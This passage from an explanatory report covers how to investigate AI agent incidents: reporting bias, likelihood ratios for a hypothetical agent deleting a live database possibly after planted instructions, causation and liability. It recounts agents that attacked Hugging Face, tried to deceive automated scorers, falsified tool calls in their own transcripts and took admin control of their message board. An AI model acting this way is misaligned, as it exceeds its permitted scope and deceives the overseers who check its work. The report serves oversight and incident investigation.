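An investigator who knew the two reporting rates could reverse the calculation. Only their ratio matters. If misbehaviour makes up 69 per cent of a database, its true share depends on how much more likely people are to report it than an accident:

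| Misbehaviour's reporting rate, relative to that of accidents | Misbehaviour's true share |
|---|---|
| The same | 69% |
| 5 times as high | 31% |
| 20 times as high | 10% |
| 100 times as high | 2% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for AI agents, so the database alone can't show which row is right. Collecting more reports in the same way would not help, because they would have the same bias. The investigator could limit the comparison to incidents serious enough to attract attention whatever their cause, such as deaths or long public outages. The reporting rates should then be more similar, though few cases would remain.

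The cases must also resemble the one under investigation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 51 per cent of reported incidents as intentionally caused. However, the most common purpose of the systems in the tracker was making deepfake videos, which people usually do deliberately, so the figure is a poor estimate of the chance that an agent's deletion of a database was deliberate. The share of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness has fallen. An increase in deepfakes could produce both trends even if agents were making as many mistakes as before.

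### What is missing, and how reporting could supply it

According to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, open databases hold none of the evidence that an investigation needs. Without transcripts, an investigator can't check whether an entry gives the right cause for an earlier case. The databases also lack denominators, such as the number of clean-up jobs agents ran without harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but they are scarce because few people publicise a bad command caught in time. Later corrections may never reach the original entry.

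Developers already have some of this information. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who complains to OpenAI can include a conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the logs. But developers' analyses are mostly private, follow no common standard and cover only their own products. Developers also have little incentive to publish findings that make them look bad.

Ezell and colleagues propose confidential channels or repositories where experts could examine sensitive records, with partial public releases or regular reports on trends. Confidentiality should help most with transcripts and near misses, which organisations hesitate to publish. US pilots, for example, can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. But outsiders can't check an analysis of records they can't see, and the regulators who can see them may lack the technical expertise to check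 it. Voluntary reports could reveal a new kind of failure but not its rate, because they would come only from those who chose to send them.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. A single report may be wrong, but a sudden cluster can justify an investigation. The researchers want to combine public posts with developers' monitoring data, which could show how often a behaviour occurs. They also argue that posts can raise an alarm within minutes, much sooner than the EU AI Act's reporting deadlines.

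Mandatory reporting could do more to correct the mix of causes in the database, even if it didn't capture every incident. If companies had to report incidents and reported half of the 90 accidents and half of the 10 cases of misbehaviour, the database would contain 45 and 5, in the true proportions. If a rule captured all the misbehaviour but only 10 per cent of the accidents, the database would contain 10 cases of misbehaviour and 9 accidents, and misbehaviour would still seem to account for more than half of incidents. The duty to report should therefore depend on the harm rather than the suspected cause, especially as a company may not know the real cause until it has investigated.

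Mandatory reporting has gaps too. If companies must report only serious harm, the reports leave out near misses, and a company's first account may be wrong or incomplete, as Cruise's was. The rule would need to make companies attach updates to the original report. It would also need to require figures on use, which the US order on crash reports does not.

When a person refuses an agent's destructive command at an approval step, the deployer has a near miss with the transcript intact and no damage to dispute. If deployers confidentially reported these refusals and the total number of commands reviewed, investigators could calculate how often agents propose harmful deletions and read the transcripts to find out why.

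## Weighing the explanations when records are missing

The distributor's investigator can't learn from incident databases how often each cause leads to a deleted database, so has to rely mostly on the evidence in this case. The investigator has a partial transcript, a search of it for planted text and the option of replaying the agent. Nothing yet covers the missing eleven minutes. Forensic scientists have a standard method for weighing such evidence and judging how much a gap weakens a finding.

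### Listing the explanations

The method works only if no two explanations can both be true. The original six can overlap, because the file of test databases could have contained a wrong address on the same night that an attacker planted a ticket. Each plausible combination therefore has its own row in the table. The table omits the overbroad credential and the missing approval step because the deletion required both under every explanation.

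| Explanation | File of test databases | Text the agent read | Server log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent relied on a wrong address | Lists the live server | Nothing planted | Agent's usual address |
| Agent misread correct information | Correct | Nothing planted | Agent's usual address |
| Agent knew the database was live and deleted it anyway | Either | Nothing planted; perhaps a clear warning | Agent's usual address |
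| Agent obeyed planted text | Correct | Contains an instruction | Agent's usual address |
| Wrong address and planted text together | Lists the live server | Contains an instruction | Agent's usual address |
| Intruder used stolen credentials | Either | Either | Usually an unfamiliar address |
| Something else | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The investigator should fill in these predictions before looking for the evidence. Course material from FAU (2025), a German university, gives this order: propose explanations, predict what each would leave behind, search for it, and only then judge the strength of the evidence. Biedermann and Vuille (2016), in *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, recommend the same order because it prevents experts from rationalising a result after seeing it.

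### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. It converts the odds before the evidence into the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation and a ratio below 1 supports the second. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence favors neither.

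Biedermann and Vuille apply this to a search that found nothing. A Swiss court was deciding whether to keep a man in detention on suspicion of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife. Police had detected no signal from his mobile devices at the scene, and the court remarked that this did not necessarily exclude his presence. The remark was true, but it ignored how the missing signal supported his defence. Using illustrative figures, they put the chance of detecting no signal at about 11 per cent if he was the attacker and nearly 100 per cent if he was elsewhere, which makes the missing signal about nine times more probable if he was innocent. They add that an attacker who planned ahead might have switched his phone off, and the more likely that is, the closer the ratio comes to 1.

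### A clean search with part of the input missing

The distributor's search for planted text has the same structure. Suppose the surviving records cover only 60 per cent of what the agent read that evening, because it read a great deal in the missing eleven minutes. The search detects 90 per cent of the planted instructions in the text it covers and never raises a false alarm. If an instruction was equally likely to be anywhere in the input, the chance of finding none despite an attack is

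1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46

Without an attack the search always finds nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.46. An investigator who began with a 10 per cent probability of attack should now believe

(0.1 × 0.46) / (0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9) ≈ 4.9 per cent

The 46 per cent is the chance of a clean search if there was an attack, not the chance of an attack given a clean search. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, calls confusing the two the transposed conditional or prosecutor's fallacy. A clean search is 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2, times as probable without an attack as with one. On the guidance's verbal scale for evidence based on limited data, any ratio between 1 and 3 is no help in deciding. That is a little harsh, since several independent ratios of 2 would combine into stronger evidence, but a conclusion shouldn't rest heavily on one such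 search.

The result depends on both the starting probability and the coverage:

| Probability of attack before the search | After, 30% coverage | After, 60% | After, 90% | After, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 24% | 16% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 42% | 32% | 16% | 9.1% |

In every row of the table, an attack is less likely after the search than before. But someone who started at 50 per cent still cannot conclude that there was no attack, even with complete records. Recovering more records would help more here than improving the detector. Starting from 10 per cent, a perfect search of the same 60 per cent of the input would lower the probability of an attack to 4.3 per cent, whereas applying the existing search to 90 per cent of the input would lower it to 2.1 per cent.

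The assumption that an instruction could be anywhere is doubtful here, because the gap ends at the deletion and an agent that obeys planted text may well do so soon after reading it. If 80 per cent of successful attacks would therefore have fallen inside the gap, the chance of a clean search despite an attack is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, and a 10 per cent probability of an attack falls only to 8.4 per cent. If the attacker could choose what went missing, the planted text would almost certainly be in the gap. A clean search would then be almost as likely with an attack as without one, so it would barely change the probability of an attack.

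A gap that someone could have chosen is also evidence in itself. Suppose an attacker with access to the log would have erased the planted text 20 per cent of the time, and that logging fails by accident on 2 per cent of comparable nights. The probability of both a gap and a clean search is

with an attack: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.46 ≈ 0.207

without one: 0.02

The ratio is about 10, which raises a 10 per cent probability of attack to 54 per cent. If the monitoring figures show a full disk, and logging fails half the time when that happens, 0.5 replaces 0.02. This gives 0.384 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.77, and the probability of attack falls to 7.9 per cent. All these figures are invented, but it is worth checking whether the disk was full, because that affects the result far more than how well the search tool performed.

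### Adding a replay

Next, the investigator finds that the file did list the live server's address. They rebuild the agent's context from the surviving records and run the model 50 times without any planted text. The model deletes the live database in 45 runs. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 78 and 97 per cent.

Repeating the deletion in a replay shows that the rebuilt context is enough to produce it, but does not show misalignment. An agent that mistakes the database for a test copy will delete it again as reliably as one that knows it is real. If the investigator expects the same repeat rate from both, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. Edited replays, which change what the agent has reason to believe, are a better test.

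The replay counts somewhat against an attack. If there was no attack, something ordinary must have prompted the deletion, so the investigator might put the chance of a high repeat rate at 60 per cent. If planted text drove the original deletion, the surviving context might still produce a high repeat rate without that text, with a chance of perhaps 20 per cent. The ratio is one third, which lowers the probability of an attack from 4.9 per cent after the search to 1.7 per cent. If the attacker chose the gap, the probability falls from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent. The replay doesn't exclude an attack in either case, because the missing minutes could also have contained planted text, giving the agent two reasons to delete the database, either of which might have been enough.

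### When two causes would each have been enough

The usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the factor in question. If correcting the file's address cuts the deletions to two in 50 replays, the wrong address passes this but-for test in the rebuilt context. But the developer might also find a planted ticket in its copy of the missing minutes, and further replays might show that the ticket leads to the deletion on its own. Correcting the address or removing the ticket would then not be enough to prevent the deletion, because the other factor would still lead to it. The but-for test would wrongly imply that neither was a cause.

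*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested this problem by simulating agents that handled payments while messages between the financial systems went missing or arrived late. In 70 episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of these episodes. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified it in all 70, with fewer replays. The agents were fixed programs that behaved identically in every replay, so the same search on a language model would need many runs of each combination. Even so, an investigator in the distributor's case who finds two suspicious inputs should test removing both together as well as each one alone.

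Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause deals with the problem by allowing the but-for test under changed circumstances. Write *F* for the wrong address, *T* for the planted ticket and *D* for the deletion, with the credential and the missing approval step in place:

*D* = *F* ∨ *T*

To test *F*, imagine that the ticket was absent. The deletion now depends on the address, so *F* was a cause, and the same reasoning makes *T* a cause. The early version of the definition has three conditions:

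- The factor and the harm both happened.
- Under some change to other factors, removing this factor prevents the harm, while leaving it in place still produces the harm, even if events along the way go as they really did.
- No part of the proposed cause would be enough to meet the second condition alone.

The words about events along the way rule out factors that never took effect. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. But his rock never hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, his throw makes no difference. The same reasoning rules out a planted ticket that the agent would have read at 2.20 a.m., six minutes after it deleted the database for another reason.

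The Halpern–Pearl definition of causality has several versions. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern presents a stricter one, under which things people would ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any version is the right one, and tries only to show that a definition is useful. Lawyers have a similar rule, the NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives conditions under which a version of that test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. An investigator's report should therefore name the test it used.

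### Degree of responsibility

Calling every factor a cause hides a difference that people care about. In an election won 11–0, each vote was a cause of the victory, but no single vote mattered much. Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before one more switch changes the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, any majority voter could have changed the result alone. For each of them *k* is 0 and the degree is 1.

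For the distributor, with a wrong address and a planted ticket that were each sufficient, the degrees are:

| Factor | Other changes needed | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that permits the deletion | 0 | 1 |
| No approval step | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong address in the file | 1 (remove the ticket) | 1/2 |
| Planted ticket | 1 (correct the file) | 1/2 |

These add up to 3, so they are not shares of the blame. They aren't probabilities either, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out. They also don't show that whoever issued the credential behaved worse than the attacker. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions someone could have taken, so the measure can't separate misalignment from a mistake. They account for beliefs with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the person thought possible beforehand.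 If one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and nobody knows which, that marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The numbers also depend on how the investigator divides up the case. If the attacker had planted five tickets, each sufficient on its own, and the investigator counted them separately, the degree for the wrong address would drop from 1/2 to 1/6 even though the file hadn't changed. Counting the tickets as one factor avoids this. Another difficulty is that a language model can act differently on the same input. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the measure to systems whose behavior is partly random.

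When records are missing, the investigator can give a range. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, do this for groups of AI agents by calculating the degree for everything the missing record could have contained, given the surviving evidence. Suppose the distributor's investigator knows about the wrong address but not whether the gap contained a sufficient planted instruction. The degree is then between 1/2 and 1 for the wrong address, and between 0 and 1/2 for planted text. Du and Chen prove that destroying a record can widen such a range but can't clear the party it would have implicated, provided that every agent signs its messages, all influence passes through the recorded channel and nobody steals a signing key. The distributor's system meets none of these conditions, so its investigator can still calculate ranges but can't assume that a destroyed record would not clear the responsible party.

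### Objections and replies

Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020) argue in *Digital evidence exceptionalism* that assigning a probability doesn't require a count of similar events, because a probability measures somebody's uncertainty about a single event. They are responding to the digital forensics researcher Graeme Horsman, who called such figures arbitrary and "therefore meaningless and unreliable". They add that the reasoning is useful even without exact numbers. For example, an investigator who knows only that a clean search is more probable without an attack than with one can still treat a clean search as evidence against an attack.

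This is a good defence of using probabilities, but it doesn't make a guess accurate. The distributor can measure how much its records cover, and can plant test instructions to measure how often its search finds them. It can't measure the 10 per cent starting probability or the 20 per cent chance that an attacker would erase the log, and incident databases can't supply these figures because their mix of cases is biased. The Forensic Science Regulator requires experts to disclose when a probability is subjective. Publishing the likelihood ratio separately lets readers who disagree with the starting probability use their own.

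Intuition is a poor source of starting probabilities too. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about an AI system that chose a harmful way to reach a user's innocent goal. On average, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. Those ratings may have been reasonable, because the story made the AI's choice clear. But an investigator who relies on the same instinct when records are missing will start biased against the agent.

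Treating dependent evidence as independent causes a different error. The agent's written reasoning, its later apology and its summary of the session may all repeat one false belief, and an investigator who multiplies their three ratios counts that belief three times. The Regulator warns that this overstates the evidence. Multiplying can also understate it. In the example of the attacker who might erase the log, the gap alone has a ratio of 10.8. Multiplying it by 0.46 for the clean search gives a 36 per cent probability of attack, when the correct figure is 54 per cent. An attacker who erased the planted text also guaranteed that the search would find nothing, so the investigator has to assess the two observations together.

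The most serious objection concerns explanations that nobody listed, because their probability goes to the listed ones instead. In Sharma's simulations, a method that could test only the agent's decisions attributed to the agent every loss that a faulty message had caused, $114,383 in all. Repairing what the method identified recovered none of the money. Du and Chen gave language models 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible. The models named a culprit every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment.

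Keeping a row for "something else" helps, but only if the investigator lets it win. Suppose that row starts at 10 per cent and the evidence would be quite ordinary under it, with a probability of 20 per cent, but has only a 1 per cent probability under the named explanations. The row then rises to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69 per cent

The 20 per cent is little better than a guess, since no definite predictions follow from an unnamed explanation. The practical rule, which comes from the Regulator, is to look for another explanation before comparing the listed ones if the evidence is very improbable under all of them.

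### Grading the findings

Forensic experts report the strength of the evidence and leave the conclusion to the court. According to *Communicating uncertainty*, from LRCFS, a research centre at the University of Dundee, they can give a single likelihood ratio, a range or an equivalent phrase. On the Regulator's scale, a ratio of 3 to 10 is "slightly more probable", up to 100 is "more probable", up to 1,000 is "much more probable", and anything higher is "very much more probable". Without good data, a single observation is unlikely to justify a ratio above 1,000. The Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematical research centre in Cambridge, has published a recommendation that experts quantify error rates where reliable figures exist and that statisticians explain in words any uncertainty they can't include.

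Biedermann and Kotsoglou object to experts at a trial using scales that state a conclusion directly. A safety investigator has a different job and does have to reach findings, but can still report the likelihood ratios beside them. Four grades would be enough for most cases:

- **Established:** direct records support the finding, and no reasonable change of assumption would reverse it.
- **Probable:** the finding is more likely than not under every reasonable assumption.
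- **Unlikely:** it is less likely than not under every reasonable assumption.
- **Undetermined:** reasonable assumptions lead to different answers, or the evidence is equally probable either way.

"Undetermined" is a result of the calculation and should not be a refuge for an investigator who hasn't done one. Suppose the distributor's log was open to tampering and nobody knows whether the disk was full. If logging rarely fails by accident, the search, the gap and the replay together give a 28 per cent probability of attack from a starting point of 10 per cent, but 60 per cent from a starting point of 30. Before the developer's copy arrives, the findings might be:

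| Finding | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The credential permitted the deletion and nothing required approval | Established | Evidence that someone altered the saved settings |
| The file listed the live server as a test database | Established | Evidence that someone edited the file afterwards |
| The agent issued the command | Probable | Signs of an intruder on the agent's machine |
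| The wrong address was enough to cause the deletion | Probable | Replays with the complete input |
| The missing minutes contained planted text | Undetermined | Disk-usage figures; the developer's copy |
| The agent knew that the database was live | Undetermined | A warning in the missing input; edited replays |

The last column lists records for the investigator to request. If the developer's copy supplies all the missing input and a search of it finds nothing, a starting probability of 10 per cent falls to 1.1 per cent, and one of 30 per cent falls to 4.1 per cent. The investigator can then change the finding on planted text from "undetermined" to "unlikely", as long as the attacker could not have tampered with the developer's copy too.

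## Who investigates, with what access, and who is held responsible

The distributor can ask the developer for its copy of the records from the missing eleven minutes, but the developer may refuse. An investigation's findings depend partly on who can demand such records, who chooses the questions and who can remove material before publication.

### What each investigator can obtain

| Investigator | Can compel | Can publish | Can conclude | Interest in the answer |
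|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own staff, model and training records | Whatever it chooses | Most about why the model acted | Reputation, liability, trade secrets |
| Deployer | Its own staff, logs and settings | Its own account, within its contracts | Most about access and instructions | Moving the blame to the developer |
| Contracted outsider | Nothing | What the agreement allows | Answers to the agreed questions | Keeping access for future work |
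| Transport safety board | Documents, testimony and wreckage | Its own report | Probable cause and recommendations | Little, unless its own past advice is in question |
| Prosecutor or attorney general | Documents and testimony, if the courts agree | Court filings | Whether somebody broke the law | Winning the case |

The developer can run tests that nobody else can, but it has the most to lose from the results. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as mainly an operational failure and changed its view after further tests. The distributor would instead be tempted to blame the model, because that finding could help it recover its losses.

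Even a safety board needs help from the company it is investigating. The NTSB lets manufacturers take part as formal parties because they understand their own equipment, and in the Tempe case it relied on Uber to play back the car's data. It can also exclude a manufacturer, as it did in April 2018 when it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for releasing information that the NTSB had not yet checked.

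### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI contracted outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven questions they had agreed with the company on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

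| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they meant for release? | About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model not meant for release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public |
| What instructions did they have? | To solve tasks in the hacking test ExploitGym using one specified vulnerability; later, requests from other agents |
| What happened, in order? | Agents set up a shared message board on 8 July, found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and attacked in force on 11 July |
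| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted information about how the test was scored; many recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They worked on deceiving automated checks, but rarely wrote about deceiving people |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes; some 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way |

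Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers. They didn't submit them because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents' search for ways to fool the scorer they expected led to the attack on Hugging Face.

That false belief and the impossible tasks help explain the attack, but they do not make it a mistake. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." At least one other agent refused to take part.

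OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period left out the message boards that agents had improvised during training since May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI covered a longer period in its own 37-page report, published the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The outside investigators had not seen or checked that report.

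The cut-off also weakened the evidence from inside the period. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The agents could therefore have altered earlier messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely because every attempt they had seen to delete a message had failed, but they had no transcripts from the later days to check.

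### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. At the end of that visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and could not tell how much was missing. On a second visit they drew random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

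OpenAI then invited them back for two more days and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple keyword search, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true share could be as low as 95 per cent. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that they held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

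Any investigator who depends on an interested party for records can use the same test if there is a second record to sample from. The extra visits also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. They eventually found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case they found was an obvious small-scale trial, so they may have missed more skilful falsification.

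Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could rerun those agents without the message board, or with a solvable task, to see whether they still attacked. The investigators' conclusions about motive rest on the agents' written reasoning, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy, a later investigator could still ask for those tests.

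### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Even at an average of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, each transcript would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, although it had also taken part in the attack. It made ordinary errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data while preparing a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had another copy review the summary, it suggested the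 first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

A second copy of the same model is a poor check because it probably shares the first one's bias. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They found no instance of this but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

This weakness affects the count of messages on the board, which requires little judgement, less than the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. That finding depends on Sol detecting and reporting deception, and Sol already tended to excuse the agents. A stronger design would also use a model from another developer, and have people read a random sample of passages before seeing either model's summary. OpenAI might have objected to giving its confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, but running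 an openly available model on its own machines would avoid that problem.

### Objections to the investigation's independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the authors paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

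Critics called the team too small and the questions too narrow. They also argued that nobody should call a report independent if its subject can edit it, and that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. Wijk and colleagues concede that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

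None of these objections shows that a particular finding is wrong. The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and the company twice invited the investigators back when they said their data were incomplete. The objection about scope is harder to answer, because the report leaves out the subjects on which OpenAI was most likely to be at fault, including training, safeguards and the company's response. The lack of findings on these subjects is therefore not evidence in the company's favour.

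### What METR proposed and what Anthropic agreed

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. One covers the models and safeguards involved in the misbehaviour, how the agents' reasoning developed, and any deception or collusion. The other covers the misbehaviour's origins, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause.

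Anthropic later agreed to an investigation of its own four incidents on terms that come closer to the proposal:

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
| Transcripts | Complete enough to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July onwards | Includes transcripts from outside the incident period |
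| Models | Run every model involved | Main model unavailable | Not specified |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training data | Search it for similar behaviour; ideally, test the effect of removing parts | Outside the agreed scope | Not specified |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but an extension still needs Anthropic's consent, as did the investigation. The wider access to transcripts could show whether an incident was a one-off.

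### Whether a public body can investigate

Several public bodies can compel evidence about AI agents, but neither the United States nor the European Union has a body whose general job is to find out why an agent caused harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates causes, but only of transport accidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. As far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

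One proposal is a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with power to demand documents and testimony and to bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, the body could open an investigation only after defined triggers and would have to limit it to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. This would fix the main weakness of the OpenAI investigation, because the party under investigation would no longer set the questions. The new agency would still need people who can run and interpret tests on advanced models.

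DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November on a proposal before Congress. The board would have no powers until the bill became law, and much of its ability to investigate would then depend on whether it could issue subpoenas. An earlier federal panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, could not, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

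State attorneys general have gone furthest so far. In August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California sued the company on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it then answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

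California calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from that conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the company's reply that it has published detailed reports and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. A court may decide whether OpenAI withheld evidence. The dispute already shows that a subpoena can take months to produce records, and a company facing a lawsuit has more reason to say as little as possible.

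In the European Union, the AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts. The European Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so the AI Office's powers apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the internal model behind most of the attack.

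### How responsibility passes to people and companies

An agent has no money and no legal personality, so a court looks for a person or organisation whose conduct or product led to the harm. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for the chatbot's wrong advice about refunds.

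The distributor's case could involve five parties:

| Party | Possible ground for liability | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model ignored warnings or obeyed planted text when a safer design was available | Contract terms that limit liability; the missing record |
| Deployer (the distributor) | It gave the agent too much access, and its customers suffered | Showing what a competent company would have done |
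| User (the engineer) | The instruction was careless | An employer usually pays for mistakes made at work |
| Attacker | Deliberate interference | Finding the attacker, and any money |
| Tool or scaffolding supplier | The tool returned a false address, or the supplier switched off confirmation | Proving what the tool did that night |

Finding that the agent was misaligned does not settle whether the developer is liable. The agent's knowledge does not automatically count as the developer's, so a claimant who alleges carelessness has to show that the developer knew, or should have known, that the model might behave this way. Records of earlier incidents are therefore valuable evidence, which gives companies a reason to resist handing them over.

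### Negligence and shared fault

To win a negligence claim, the claimant normally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the loss. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss it would prevent and *L* the size of that loss. Suppose an approval step would cost the distributor $3,000 a year in staff time, and losing the database would cost $400,000. If the chance of a preventable deletion is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is $8,000 and leaving out the step is careless. At 0.1 per cent the expected loss is $400, and leaving it out is reasonable.

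Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but it shows why published incidents matter. A company that had never heard of an agent deleting live data could defend the lower figure, but this is harder now that the PocketOS and Replit incidents are public.

When several parties were careless, many courts divide the loss by percentage, as the jury did in Benavides v. Tesla. The percentages largely reflect how badly each party behaved rather than how much of the loss it caused.

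Suppose a court finds the distributor 50 per cent at fault, the scaffolding's supplier 30 per cent and the developer 20 per cent. Under pure comparative fault, the distributor recovers $200,000 of its $400,000 loss. Some US states would give it nothing, because they bar claimants who are 50 per cent or more at fault. If the supplier is bankrupt, the developer pays $80,000 where each defendant owes only its own share, but the full $200,000 where they are jointly liable.

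The distributor's case may never reach that stage, because software contracts often cap a business customer's claims and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

### The EU Product Liability Directive and missing evidence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive helps some claimants when the defendant holds the evidence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

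A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The directive also tells courts when to presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
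| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
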